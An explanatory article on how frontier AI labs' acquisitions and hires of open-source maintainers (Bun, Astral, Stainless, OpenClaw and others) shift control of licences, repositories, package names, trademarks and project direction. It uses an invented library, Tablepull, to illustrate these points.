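# What happens to open-source AI projects when frontier labs absorb their maintainers

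## What maintainers control and how a company can take it over

Open-source software has a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code. *Governance in Practice* (Oliveira, Conte and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 90% for the share of commercial programs that contain some. Each project has maintainers, the people with the right to accept changes and publish new versions. Since December 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have bought companies behind widely used open-source tools or hired the tools' maintainers. All three are frontier labs, companies that train the most capable general AI models. Anyone may already copy the code, so the labs must be getting something else, which depends on what the maintainers held before the deal.

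### How a small project runs

Tablepull is an invented Python library that extracts tables from PDF files so that AI agents (systems in which a model uses tools and takes actions over many steps) can read them. Ines wrote the first version alone and published it on GitHub, the most widely used site for hosting open-source code, under the MIT licence, which is short and very common. Forty people have since sent in improvements. One of them, Marek, sent in so many that Ines gave him the right to accept changes too.

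An outsider who wants to change Tablepull copies its code, edits the copy and opens a "pull request", a proposal to merge the edit into the original. Ines or Marek reviews it and merges it or turns it down. Every few weeks Ines bundles the merged changes into a release and uploads it to PyPI, the registry from which Python programmers install packages. Programs that depend on Tablepull are downstream of it, and the PDF reader that Tablepull depends on is upstream. Most downstream users type the package's name into an installer and receive whatever Ines uploaded last, without ever looking at the GitHub page.

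Nobody elected Ines, and *Understanding governance for your growing project*, a newcomer's manual from Open Source Guides, calls her position "Benevolent Dictator for Life". Small projects probably have one by default because they have only one or two maintainers. *Patterns in the Transition From Founder-Leadership to Community Governance of Open Source* (Noori, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) traces this to the hosting platforms, where every project starts with a single founder and most stay that way, with no formal accountability to their users. Some large projects have changed their governance. Python, for instance, replaced its single leader with an elected board.

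Few open-source projects have written governance rules. Oliveira and colleagues searched the thousand most popular GitHub projects under each of eight licences for governance files. Of the 8,000 projects, 54 (0.67%) had one with any content. The search caught only files with "governance" in the name, so the true share is surely higher, but it would have to be many times higher for written rules to be common. Only seven of the 54 files dealt with money. The same job title also carried different powers in different projects, so when a lab hires a project's "maintainer", we can't tell from the title alone what that person could do there.

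### The separate things someone controls

For Tablepull there are eight.

- Copyright in the existing code. Whoever writes code owns it by default, so Ines owns her files and each contributor owns the lines they sent in. Riehle (2021) describes copyright in a healthy community project as widely shared for this reason. Some of it may belong to contributors' employers.
- The licence of future versions. Somebody decides on what terms Tablepull 3.0 will appear. Publishing later versions under different terms is called relicensing. It does not reach back to copies already out in the world.
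- Repository administration. In GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations*, the "admin" role covers adding and removing people, setting the rules for merging, and transferring, archiving or deleting the whole repository.
- The right to merge changes. The lower "write" role is enough for this, and Marek has it. An admin can require a second person's approval for every merge, and can also merge without it.
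- Release keys and package names. These are the passwords and cryptographic keys that let Ines upload a new version under the name Tablepull. They are separate from the repository: according to GitHub's *Transferring a repository*, packages may move along with a transferred repository or lose their link to it, depending on the registry. One person can therefore hold the code's home while another holds the name that users install.
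- The trademark, meaning the legal right to stop others from using the name or logo in a confusing way.
- The private security inbox. People who find a vulnerability report it there, so that attackers do not learn of it before a fix exists. Whoever reads the inbox knows of flaws first, and decides whether to publish a security advisory, the formal report of a vulnerability. On GitHub, creating one takes admin rights.
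- The maintainers' working time.

A permissive licence also allows reuse in closed products. Open Source Initiative's *The MIT License* permits anyone to use, modify, publish, sublicense and sell the software, provided only that copies keep the copyright notice. SPDX's *Apache License 2.0*, a longer permissive licence, makes the copyright permission perpetual and irrevocable, and expressly withholds the right to use the licensor's trademarks.

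So a stranger who downloads Tablepull gets very broad copyright permissions, though not ownership, and may license their own modified version under other terms. These rights cover part of the first two items on the list and none of the other six. The stranger can immediately start a fork, a separately maintained copy, but they cannot upload it to PyPI as Tablepull, read the security inbox, or make Ines work on it.

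### Contributor agreements and relicensing

To change the license on everything in Tablepull, including code other people wrote, Ines would normally need every copyright holder to agree. *Real-World Recommender Systems for Academia* (2017) describes a small example, in which a project's owners had to contact everyone who had ever contributed, and the change took several months. Mozilla took from 2001 to 2006 to relicense Firefox and related software, according to Open Source Guides' *Understanding the legal implications of open source*, which warns that a large project may have to track down contributors' heirs.

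Permissive licences offer a way round this. Because the contributors have already allowed almost any reuse, Ines can publish version 3.0 under stricter terms without asking them, provided she keeps the MIT notices on their work. The company behind the database Redis did this in March 2024, when it moved all later versions from the permissive BSD licence to two licences that restrict commercial use. It had promised in 2018 that Redis would always remain under BSD. *The race to replace Redis* (Brockmeier, 2024) explains that the company could change the licence because outside developers had contributed under BSD.

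A contributor licence agreement, or CLA, is a contract that someone signs before a project accepts their code. The contributor usually keeps the copyright and grants the project a licence, but the scope of that licence varies. The Linux Foundation's *Contributor License Agreements (CLAs)* points out that under the Apache Software Foundation's widely copied agreements, contributors grant more than the project's own licence gives to the public. *Real-World Recommender Systems for Academia* reprints an agreement from a service called Mr. DLib that is about as broad as a CLA can be. The operator may sell a contribution or change its licence, while the contributor keeps full rights to their own work.

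*Contributor Agreements*, a page of Producing Open Source Software, compares lighter and heavier alternatives. Under copyright assignment, contributors hand over ownership of their code, which some refuse to do. Under a Developer Certificate of Origin, they only confirm that they have the right to submit the code and that it comes in under the project's existing licence, so the project gains no special power to relicense it.

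For a project like Tablepull, then, a broad CLA lets whoever holds the agreements change the licence without asking forty contributors. A CLA matters even more under a copyleft licence, which requires people who redistribute the software to keep it under the same or compatible terms, so contributors have given no advance permission for a closed version. Redict (2024), a fork of Redis, chose a copyleft licence and no CLA so that every contributor would have to agree to any future licence change.

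*The New Dynamics of Open Source* (Foster, 2024) names two conditions for a company to relicense a project: control of its governance, and a legal means such as a CLA with copyright assignment. The second condition seems easy to meet for permissive projects, since the licence already supplies most of the legal means. The Redis case doesn't show how much a CLA adds, because the company also used one, according to Redict. A lab that takes over an MIT project could probably close later versions even without signed agreements, but it would need control of the repository and the package name for users to receive the closed version as the normal update.

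### Four ways a lab can come in

If a frontier lab takes an interest in Tablepull, it can buy a company, hire Ines, hire Ines while a foundation takes the project, or just send money. A foundation here is a non-profit that holds a project's assets and sets rules for running it. The table shows who ends up holding what in each case.

| | Lab buys the company | Lab hires Ines only | Lab hires Ines, foundation takes the project | Lab sponsors |
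|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright in existing code | Lab has the company's share; outsiders keep theirs | Ines and contributors | Ines and contributors | Ines and contributors |
| Licence of future versions | Lab | Ines, as the lab's employee | Foundation | Ines |
| Repository administration | Lab | Ines, as the lab's employee | Foundation | Ines |
| Right to merge | Lab's staff, and Marek if the lab keeps him on | Ines and Marek | Whoever qualifies under the foundation's rules | Ines and Marek |
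| Release keys and package name | Lab | Ines, as the lab's employee | Foundation | Ines |
| Trademark | Lab | Ines, as the lab's employee | Foundation | Ines |
| Security inbox | Lab | Ines, as the lab's employee | People the foundation appoints | Ines |
| Ines's working time | Lab | Lab | Lab | Ines |

Now suppose Ines had earlier founded Tablepull Ltd, transferred her copyright, the repository, the package name and the trademark to it, and asked contributors to sign a CLA with it. By buying the company, the lab gets nearly everything in one transaction. Outside contributors still own the code they wrote, but the company also has rights to that code under the CLA. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Literature Review of Commercial Participation in Open Source Software*, call a project with a single corporate owner "commercial open source" and give Oracle's control of the MySQL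 database as an example. The owner decides what goes into the code and what to build next.

If the lab hires only Ines, little formal control changes hands, since she keeps the passwords and the admin account. But she now has a manager, and the lab probably has some claim on what she writes from then on, because many employment contracts give the employer a degree of control over projects related to its business. Whether such a hire changes the project depends a lot on what the employer wants. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created Redis, worked on it for VMware from 2010, for its spin-off Pivotal from 2013 and for Redis Labs from 2015 to 2020. The core database kept its BSD license until four years after he stepped down.

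In the technology industry, "acqui-hire" means a deal made mainly to hire a team, with or without buying its company. Because the word covers both arrangements, a reader who sees it in an announcement can't tell from it who holds the trademark and the package name.

When a foundation is involved, the lab pays for the labour and the foundation becomes the project's steward, with lasting responsibility for it. If the foundation holds the power to relicense Tablepull and delete its repository, the lab cannot do either by instructing Ines. Whether the foundation holds those powers needs checking, because some foundations are only fiscal sponsors, which accept donations on a project's behalf, usually for a percentage. Tablepull could have a fiscal sponsor while Ines keeps every password. At the Apache Foundation, people contribute as individuals and never as a company, but a lab can still influence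 the contributors it employs.

Sponsorship transfers none of the eight items. Ines might work fewer hours at her day job and more on Tablepull, but the lab can pressure her only by ending its payments, which may be effective if she has come to rely on the money. On GitHub, sponsorship sometimes includes access to a repository, though not necessarily the right to change the code.

### Why direction can change under the same licence

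Suppose the lab hires Ines and nothing else changes. She now works on Tablepull forty hours a week, up from ten, while Marek works on it for five. The lab wants Tablepull to work well with its own agent product, so Ines builds support for that first. A pull request that adds support for a competitor's product goes unreviewed, because reviewing it would take her two days and nobody at work has asked for it. A year later, Tablepull suits the lab's customers best. The MIT licence has not changed, and nobody has broken a rule. The licence governs what people may do with copies of the code, but the project's direction depends on hundreds of small choices about what to write and what to merge, and Ines makes most of them.

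Tablepull is typical in this. In *Myth*, Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024) calculated the "truck factor" of 36,464 GitHub projects, meaning how many developers would have to stop contributing before a project was in danger of dying. Projects most commonly had a single core developer. Almost 90% had at some point lost their whole core team, defined as nobody in it contributing for a year, and only 27% of those attracted a new core developer, nearly always just one. These figures probably overstate the danger for a famous tool, because the sample includes projects with as few as 20 stars and ten contributors, and older projects and those with more contributors recovered more often. However, the data does not count a maintainer as lost if a lab hires them and they keep committing code, even if their work now follows the lab's priorities.

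*On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (2019), the smaller study that Nourry and colleagues repeated, argues that public code may not be enough for others to take over a project, because a newcomer also needs time, technical and social skills, and familiarity with the field. One developer in the study disagrees and says others could simply take over. Some of the developers surveyed thought abandonment was a less serious problem when a company backs the project, and the paper recommends company support as one remedy. This is a fair argument for a lab's involvement, since Tablepull is less likely to be abandoned if Ines is paid to maintain it than if she does so at night.

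However, outside contributors do not by themselves take control away from the company. Redis changed the project's licence even though people from other companies had made most of the commits (recorded changes to the code) in the year before. Among people with at least five commits that year, Foster counted twelve from other companies, who made 54% of all commits, and six Redis employees, who made 28%. The employees' commits included some very large changes, though, and added far more lines.

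## Which projects the labs took in, and why both sides agreed

Anthropic made the first of these deals in December 2025, when it bought the company behind Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, installs packages and runs tests. Two months later OpenAI hired Peter Steinberger, the creator of OpenClaw, an AI agent for personal use that had become famous in about a month. In March 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo, which makes a tool for testing AI applications, and Astral. Astral makes uv, Ruff and ty, which Python programmers use to install packages, tidy code and catch errors. *Thoughts on OpenAI acquiring Astral and uv/ruff/ty* (Willison, 2026) reports that uv was downloaded more than 126 million times in one month.

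The later deals have less to do with open source. Stainless, which joined Anthropic in May, ran an online service that generated code libraries for other companies. Ona runs agents in the cloud so that they keep working when a developer's laptop is off. Its official name is Gitpod GmbH, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI acquires AI agent orchestration startup Ona* (2026). Pierre Computer Company makes components for browsing files and reviewing code changes, and runs a service that stores code. Conductor is an app that runs several coding agents at once on different parts of a project.

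| Date | Buyer | Project | Licence | Arrangement | Stated promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Anthropic | Bun | MIT | Buys the company | Stays open source under MIT, with the same team, developed in public |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | OpenClaw | MIT | Hires the creator; project goes to a foundation | Stays open and independent; creator gets time to work on it |
| 9 March 2026 | OpenAI | Promptfoo | MIT | Buys the company | Stays open source and keeps supporting many companies' models |
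| 19 March 2026 | OpenAI | Astral (uv, Ruff, ty) | Permissive | Buys the company | OpenAI "plans to support" the open-source products |
| 18 May 2026 | Anthropic | Stainless | Closed, hosted service | Company joins Anthropic; service closes | Customers keep the code they have already generated |
| 11 June 2026 | OpenAI | Ona | Commercial platform | Buys the company | Existing customer commitments hold until closing; nothing on open source |
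| 4 November 2026 | OpenAI | Pierre | Open-source libraries; commercial storage service | Buys the company | Libraries stay open source; storage service continues after closing |
| 4 November 2026 | Meta | Conductor | Commercial app | Buys the company | Local and phone features continue for now; cloud service ends 20 November |

The companies or people involved announced these deals themselves. The details about Conductor come from two press reports, Dina's *Meta buys Conductor, the AI coding app that runs agents in parallel* (2026) and Cornelißen's *Meta und OpenAI kaufen Coding-Agent-Startups* (2026), which cites a post by Conductor's founder, Charlie Holtz. The promises about Pierre come from a summary of OpenAI's announcement in Newsroom America's *OpenAI to Acquire Pierre Computer Company* (2026).

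Some of the sales were not yet complete when the companies announced them. OpenAI needed regulatory approval for Astral, Ona and Pierre, and each was to remain a separate company until closing, so an announcement alone doesn't show that control has changed hands. Promptfoo's sale also had conditions, but by April 2026 Promptfoo's GitHub page listed it as "now part of OpenAI". Bun announced its sale as already complete. Stainless mentioned no conditions and began to close its service the day it announced the sale. Steinberger took a job, so there was no sale to complete.

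The promises also vary in strength. Bun's specifies a licence, while OpenAI's promise about Astral is a plan to "support" the tools, which it could keep with one engineer or thirty. The promises about open source matter mainly for future versions, and none has an end date or a penalty. In a comment on the day of the announcement, which Willison reprints, Astral engineer Douglas Creager wrote that nobody could guarantee how motives would change years later, and that Astral had chosen permissive licences for that reason.

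### What the labs wanted

Anthropic bought Bun because its coding agent, Claude Code, depends on it. Claude Code reaches millions of users as a Bun executable, a single file that contains both the agent and the program that runs it. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's revenue had reached a rate of $1 billion a year by November 2025, six months after its public release. "If Bun breaks, Claude Code breaks," Bun's founder, Jarred Sumner, wrote in Bun's announcement of the deal, concluding that Anthropic had a direct incentive to keep Bun excellent.

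This is a good argument for the parts of Bun that Claude Code uses, such as fast startup and single-file executables, but a weaker one for the rest. Bun also includes clients for several databases and is meant to replace Node.js, the standard program for running JavaScript on servers. A coding agent probably needs little of that. The incentive would also fade if Anthropic moved Claude Code off Bun.

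Anthropic's reason for buying Bun is less obvious, since the licence already let it use the code for free and Sumner's team had been prioritising the Claude Code team's issues for months. Willison thought Anthropic mainly wanted to keep a crucial dependency maintained. It may also have wanted to keep Bun from its competitors, since Sumner had talked to many of them about joining. If one of them had bought Bun, Claude Code, Anthropic's best-known product, would have depended on a rival's staff for fixes to Bun.

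Dependence explains some of the other deals too. When OpenAI announced the Pierre purchase, it noted that the app for Codex, its coding agent, already used Pierre's libraries to show files and changes. Anthropic had used Stainless to generate all its official code libraries since the early days of its programming interface. With Ona, OpenAI was buying more of what Codex needed to keep working after a user closes their laptop, because OpenAI described Codex's most valuable work as stretching over hours or days.

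Astral fits this explanation less well. The command-line version of Codex is a Rust program, so it doesn't need a Python installer to run. OpenAI (2026) said it wanted agents to work more directly with tools that developers already use. Fast error-checking helps an agent check each edit and correct itself, but an agent can already run Ruff like any other program. Willison was not convinced that building Astral's tools into Codex would make a meaningful difference.

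He found the staff a more convincing reason. Astral employs some of the best Rust engineers, and he suggested that one of them, BurntSushi, might alone be worth the purchase price. The teams are small and hard to replace. Promptfoo had 23 people, including sales and operations staff, and Bun had 14 around the time of its first stable release in 2023. A lab hiring such people one at a time would have to persuade each of them, and would get a group that had never worked together.

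After a purchase, these people work for a product group. Astral's and Ona's staff were to join the Codex team, Stainless's joined the team behind Anthropic's developer platform, and Conductor's went to Meta's Superintelligence Labs to work on what Holtz called "the next interface". Willison warned from experience that a deal for a product and its team can later become a deal for the team alone. Conductor lost much of its product almost immediately, as its cloud service was due to shut down 16 days after Meta bought the company.

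Finally, a lab that controls a popular tool can steer it towards its own products, as in the Tablepull example. Willison describes a worse possibility, that OpenAI could use its ownership of uv as leverage against Anthropic, many of whose customers presumably write Python. Bun gives Anthropic similar leverage, since OpenCode and FactoryAI, two other makers of coding tools, also build on it. Sumner expected the relationship to resemble the one between Google's Chrome browser and V8, the JavaScript engine inside it, with more independence for Bun. Node.js has run on V8 for many years, which offers some reassurance that other companies will keep their access to Bun, but Google sets V8's priorities, and Anthropic could do the same with Bun's.

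None of the announcements mentions a plan to hold a tool back from competitors, and an open-source licence would make that hard. It would be easier with Conductor. Conductor had no models of its own and ran agents from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, while Meta had launched its own coding agent, Muse Code, in August 2026. Holtz announced something new for early 2027 but gave no details, so whether it will still run competitors' agents is unclear.

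### What happened to Stainless's customers

Stainless is the only case where a lab bought a supplier of its direct competitors and closed the service to everyone. A company that offers an API, an interface through which other people's programs can use its service, usually also publishes SDKs, libraries that make the API convenient to call from a given programming language. A company that supports six languages needs six SDKs and must update each one whenever the API changes. Stainless generated them all from one description of the API.

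OpenAI was a Stainless customer. It had once built its Python SDK by hand, which took engineers it could not spare. One of OpenAI's product staff reported in Stainless's *Customers / OpenAi* that Stainless now generated all of OpenAI's SDKs. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Just Bought a Developer Tool Used by OpenAI, Google* also lists Google, Cloudflare, Runway and Replicate as users. Stainless's founder, Rattray (2026), estimated in *Stainless is joining Anthropic* that about a quarter of the world's professional developers had used an SDK or visited a documentation site made with Stainless.

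In the same post, Rattray announced that Stainless would wind down all its hosted products. From that day, nobody could sign up or start a new project or SDK. Customers owned whatever they had already generated and could modify it as they liked.

Scalar's *The Stainless SDK generator wind-down* (2026) explains that published SDKs keep working, but once the service stops regenerating them, they fall behind the next time a Stainless customer changes its API. (Scalar sells a competing generator, which it discloses, and it recommends other companies' products in several places.) Switching to another generator can break programs that use the SDK, because the API description doesn't record what Stainless called each function and the new tool may pick other names. If a payments company's customers have all written `invoices.list` in their programs and the new SDK calls it `list_invoices`, every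 one of those programs needs editing.

It isn't clear how long existing customers had. APIMatic's *For Stainless customers* gives 1 September 2026 as the hosted platform's wind-down date. Scalar checked again on 26 September and found no published end date for existing projects. APIMatic also sells a replacement, so an early deadline helps its sales, but the date may come from Stainless's transition page, which only customers can see.

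OpenAI seems to have coped with the loss of Stainless. In early May 2026, OpenAI's page for its Python library described the library as generated "with Stainless". The November version of the documentation still describes it as generated from the same kind of API description, but no longer mentions Stainless. In between, OpenAI moved the library to a different component for handling web requests, so development clearly hadn't stopped. OpenAI probably switched to another generator or built its own, though the documentation doesn't specify which. Scalar dates Google's partnership with Speakeasy, another Stainless competitor, to September, but does not connect it to the loss of Stainless.

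The wind-down covered every customer, including those with no model to sell, so the public record doesn't show that Anthropic singled out its rivals. Another plausible explanation is that it wanted the team and saw no point in running a small business for other people. Either way, competitors had to find a replacement, while Anthropic had hired the people who built the original. OpenAI can manage that, but a company with two engineers and SDKs in five languages would find it much harder.

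Stainless's generator was closed source, so its customers had no code to copy when the service ended. Someone has since started an open-source tool called stainful that reads Stainless's configuration files, but as of September 2026 it could produce only Python. Bun is open source, so its users would still have all the code if Anthropic stopped working on it.

### Why the maintainers said yes

Bun had raised $26 million in two rounds, $7 million and then $19 million. It had enough left for over four years but no revenue. When users asked whether Bun would still exist in five or ten years, Sumner usually said the company would eventually sell cloud hosting, a plan he had come to dislike. He was more interested in AI coding tools, and a bot running Claude Code already had more merged pull requests than any other account in Bun's repository. Joining Anthropic let him skip the search for a business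 model, and he thought Anthropic was going to win.

Steinberger's case is different because he had no investors to repay. He wrote on steipete.me that OpenClaw could become a huge company, but that this didn't excite him. He had already spent 13 years building a company. He wanted to make an agent that even his mother could use, and he thought this required access to the newest models and research, which only a few companies have. He talked to the major labs for a week before choosing OpenAI, which already sponsored OpenClaw. Running costs may have mattered too, but he doesn't give them as a reason. The plan for a foundation separated his career from the project's ownership, which was possible partly because there was no company to sell.

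At Astral, investors may have had more influence on the decision to sell. In the company's announcement, its founder, Charlie Marsh, thanked the backers of three funding rounds. Willison had found earlier coverage of only the first, and he wondered how much the investors had influenced the sale, since they would presumably exchange their shares for a stake in OpenAI. Marsh's stated reason was that working at the frontier of AI seemed the best way to make programmers more productive.

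Promptfoo also had investors. Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026) reports that the company was valued at $119 million after raising $22 million the year before. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, founders Webster and D'Angelo wrote that they would gain resources and access to research on the models themselves. The founder of Ona wrote that three months earlier he had not planned to sell, and that OpenAI offered distribution on a scale his company could never reach alone.

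The founders' posts are not entirely reliable, because they are written to reassure users just after the founders have agreed to work for the buyer. Prices would help show how much the money mattered, but OpenAI did not disclose terms for Promptfoo or Ona, and Meta did not give a price for Conductor.

### Other ways to pay for the work

The founders had alternatives, and each of them costs users something.

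Bun could have lived on its venture funding for years and stayed independent, but its users would not have known how the company would eventually make money from it. Sumner admitted that "we raised $26 million" was not a great answer to questions about Bun's future, because investors eventually need a return. Python programmers had worried about Astral for the same reason since uv became popular, long before OpenAI was involved. A company looking for a return may change its software's licence, as Redis did.

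A company can earn revenue from paid hosting while keeping its tool free. The risk is that it puts its best work into the paid service, or makes the tool run better there than anywhere else. Bun planned to offer hosting tightly integrated with its own software, but abandoned the plan. Astral got further, announcing pyx, a private package registry for organisations, in August 2025. Neither Astral nor OpenAI mentioned pyx when they announced the sale, and Willison doubted that it made sense within OpenAI. Customers of a hosted service are worse off after a sale than users of the free tool, as happened to customers of Stainless and Conductor.

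A company can also sell exceptions to a strict licence. In September 2026, Speakeasy published its SDK generator under the AGPL, a copyleft licence, and it sells commercial licences to companies that want to avoid the AGPL's obligations. Users can read and run the code, but a business that wants to keep its own product closed may have to pay.

Public grants fund a project without giving it an owner or investors. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, for example, pays for work on open-source software that many others depend on. Grants cost users nothing directly, but they usually cover a defined piece of work for a limited time, and someone has to keep applying. They are better suited to funding a security review or one maintainer's salary than a team of 23.

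The last alternative is to join a company that does not train frontier models. Postman, which makes API tools, bought the SDK generator Fern in January 2026, and Fern says that its product and brand continue independently. A closer comparison for Bun is llama.cpp, an MIT-licensed program for running language models on a user's own computer, and ggml, the library underneath it. In February 2026 their creator, Georgi Gerganov, and his team joined Hugging Face, which hosts models for anyone to download. As with Bun, the maintainers became employees of a company that relies on their work, and the code stayed open source.

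Hugging Face's incentives differ from a lab's, however. It benefits when llama.cpp runs everybody's models well, because that gives people more reason to download models from its site. Anthropic has no comparable reason to make Bun work well for competing coding agents, beyond its promise and the wish to keep Bun popular. Users of llama.cpp still depend on one company's finances and priorities, though. Hugging Face has investors too, and would probably be slower to fund features that help people get their models elsewhere.

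## Who makes the decisions afterwards

After a deal, one party may have formal control of a project, meaning it owns the name, accounts and package and appoints the people who run it. The people who review changes, merge them and publish releases have practical control, and they may work for someone else. If a foundation owned Tablepull while Ines, now at a lab, still reviewed nearly every change, the foundation could remove her from the project, but she would decide day to day which changes were accepted.

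Anthropic has both kinds of control over Bun, because it owns the company and employs the team. OpenAI will be in the same position with Astral once that purchase closes. Open Source Guides notes that a project that began at a company may also count as a benevolent dictatorship, with the company having the final say. Users of Bun at least know who is responsible. Steinberger and OpenAI promised to separate the two kinds of control over OpenClaw, and it is harder to tell how far they have done so.

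### The OpenClaw Foundation, step by step

On 15 February 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenClaw would "live in a foundation" with OpenAI's continued support (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*). Setting up the foundation took about five months. One listener's notes on a talk Steinberger gave in April, cussid-huaz's *OpenClaw Foundation*, attributed the delay to the American banking system. In June, The Information's *OpenClaw Struggles to Grow Up After Overnight Success* still described the project as run by a group of volunteers.

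In the meantime, OpenClaw was in the same position as Tablepull after a lab hires Ines and does nothing else. OpenClaw's contributing guide from that spring lists Steinberger as "Benevolent Dictator", followed by maintainers who each look after a part of the program, such as the Telegram connection or the iPhone app.

The Foundation announced its launch in July 2026 as a 501(c)(3), an American charity exempt from income tax. A charity has no shareholders, so OpenAI can't buy it the way Anthropic bought Bun's company. It may not pass profits to insiders, and it has to serve the public rather than a private interest. But the directors could still sell its assets at a fair price. Charity status also leaves most questions about influence open, because tax law doesn't bar a donor's employees from the board or require that contributors get a vote.

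The paid staff may matter more. The OpenClaw Foundation named ten people in its announcement, six of them engineers, and said it was hiring more. Vincent Koc, who had been a maintainer since at least March, became chief architect. If OpenAI moved Steinberger to other work, OpenClaw would still have six paid engineers, which no volunteer project can count on.

AI Engineer's *OpenClaw*, a profile on a conference website, names Dave Morin as the Foundation's chair. Morin, who founded the investment firm Offline Ventures, was the first board member from outside the project and has promised that OpenClaw will stay independent wherever Steinberger works. A firm called Offline Holdings is among the major donors. If the two firms are related, as their names suggest, Morin has helped fund the Foundation he chairs. That isn't improper, and it gives the Foundation a backer other than OpenAI.

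The other major donors the Foundation lists are Lobster Computer Company, the University of Michigan and OpenAI. Michigan gave the most, but the Foundation published no amounts, and the ranking may leave out help in kind. OpenAI also supports inference (running AI models), which could easily be one of the project's larger costs because its maintainers use agents heavily to write and review code. OpenAI has used its Codex Security tool to look for weaknesses in OpenClaw as well.

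### Steinberger's two jobs

When the Foundation launched, Steinberger wrote on X, "OpenAI hired me, not OpenClaw," and added that the Foundation had sponsors rather than owners. The Foundation's announcement, signed "Dave & Peter", says that "Peter keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones." These statements can both be true, because Steinberger was describing formal control and the announcement describes practical control. OpenAI does not own the Foundation, but Steinberger reports to a manager at OpenAI.

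According to the Foundation, Steinberger also leads Claw Labs, a team OpenAI set up to work on "shared product improvements", presumably ones that both OpenClaw and OpenAI's own products can use. When OpenAI hired him, Altman expected his work on personal agents to "quickly become core to our product offerings" (post reprinted in Tsai, 2026).

Suppose Claw Labs develops a much better way for an agent to remember what its user has told it. Steinberger could put it into OpenClaw, where people who run Anthropic's or Google's models would get it on the same day as everyone else. Or OpenAI could keep it for ChatGPT for six months. He should want to release it immediately as OpenClaw's lead, but he might have good reasons to wait as a manager at OpenAI. The Foundation does not appear to have published a rule for this kind of conflict, such as one requiring him to leave certain decisions to Koc.

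There is decent evidence that OpenAI doesn't dominate the daily work. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* features seven of the project's maintainers. Two work for the Foundation, one for Red Hat, three for small firms, and only Steinberger for OpenAI. GitHub picked these people for a video, so their affiliations don't show who merges which changes. But the Foundation also reports that Tencent has added full-time maintainers, and cussid-huaz says OpenAI deliberately limits its own contributions to avoid appearing to control the project.

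The first big release after the launch doesn't look like a favour to OpenAI either. *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding* (Franzen, 2026) describes how Steinberger and his co-developers turned a personal agent into something closer to a shared workspace for companies, with role-based permissions and auditing. This changed the direction of a project whose Foundation promises an agent that "answers to you and you alone". Atlassian and other business partners had pressed for auditing and identity controls, and Microsoft builds its own workplace agent on OpenClaw. These companies probably gained at least as much from the release as OpenAI did.

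Still, much seems to depend on Steinberger. GitHub found no single path to becoming a maintainer. Koc recalls that Steinberger ignored him at first, so he worked on security to get his attention. That is a normal way to join a young project, but it means Steinberger chose many of the people who now share control with him. Thousands of pull requests are waiting, and some contributors have opened hundreds each, so whoever decides which ones to look at already has much of the practical control.

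### What the Foundation has not made public

The Foundation reportedly has a charter and a technical steering committee, but it does not seem to have published the charter, any bylaws or a list of the committee's members. Morin is the only director who is easy to identify, and it isn't clear how many others there are, who appoints them, or whether OpenAI has a seat. There is also no public rule for replacing Steinberger if he leaves, falls out with the board or has to choose between his two jobs.

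Some of this should become public. American charities have to file a yearly return that names their directors, and the Foundation's first is due in May 2027 if its financial year follows the calendar. A charity must also show its application for tax exemption to anyone who asks, normally with the bylaws attached.

It isn't clear who owns the OpenClaw trademark. A company called Amantus Machina GmbH applied for it in Britain on 13 February 2026, two days before OpenAI's announcement, according to the UK Intellectual Property Office's *Trade Mark Journal No.2026/010* (2026). The company also applied for ClawHub, the name of the site where users share add-ons. Both applications are based on Austrian ones from 29 January, about when the project took its present name. Steinberger started OpenClaw in Austria, so the company is plausibly his, but the journal doesn't identify its owners. The company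 may since have transferred the OpenClaw name to the Foundation. If it hasn't, the Foundation doesn't own the name of the project it runs.

Copyright ownership is only a little clearer. By late August, OpenClaw's README, the project's front page on GitHub, carried the line "MIT © OpenClaw Foundation". That notice does not transfer copyright. AI Engineer puts the number of code contributors at more than 2,782, and most of them presumably still own the code they wrote. The Foundation most likely holds whatever Steinberger owned.

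Red Hat first announced that it was joining the OpenClaw Foundation as a founding member and would assign engineers to OpenClaw under Sally O'Malley, a core maintainer. *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future* (Watt, 2026) replaced "joins" with "sponsors" in its 9 September version. The reason is unclear. It could be a small correction, but it could also affect Red Hat's say in decisions, because in some non-profits the members elect the board and sponsors generally don't.

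### Foundations with several companies

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect AI models to tools and data. Anthropic published it in November 2024 and gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. The Linux Foundation had just launched the new foundation with three projects: MCP, an agent called goose from the payments company Block, and OpenAI's AGENTS.md, a format for instructions to coding agents. By October 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation had ten projects, according to *Agentic AI Foundation adds four more open-source AI tools* (Deutscher, 2026).

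Foundations of this type usually separate control of money from control of code. The charter of the OpenInfra Foundation, another fund within the Linux Foundation, puts a governing board in charge of raising and spending money and has each technical project follow its own charter. The Agentic AI Foundation announced a similar division at its launch. Its board decides on the budget, members and which projects to accept, while each project sets its own technical direction. A company that pays for a board seat therefore can't order MCP's maintainers to merge a change.

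The donation did not change MCP's technical leadership. MCP's rules, written before the transfer, give lead maintainers the final say over the wider group of core maintainers. Both leads worked for Anthropic at the time of the donation. The core maintainers included people from Microsoft and OpenAI, so Anthropic's competitors could at least argue against a proposal before it was adopted. Anthropic gave up the power to take back the name or put later versions under a closed licence on its own, but it kept most of its influence over what the standard contains.

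David Soria Parra, one of those leads, told Deutscher's readers that the foundation had given MCP "a neutral home". He works for Anthropic, so he is not impartial. But OpenAI and other competitors, which would have more to fear from the protocol if Anthropic still owned it, have continued to support it.

A donor can also benefit from decisions it made before handing a project over. In October OpenAI donated Open Responses, a common template for the interfaces through which programs reach AI models. OpenAI modelled the template on its own interface. Deutscher points out that programs written for OpenAI will move easily to other services that use the template and back, and that many developers already know the format. Even under neutral ownership, a company whose interface is designed differently has to do more work to adopt the standard.

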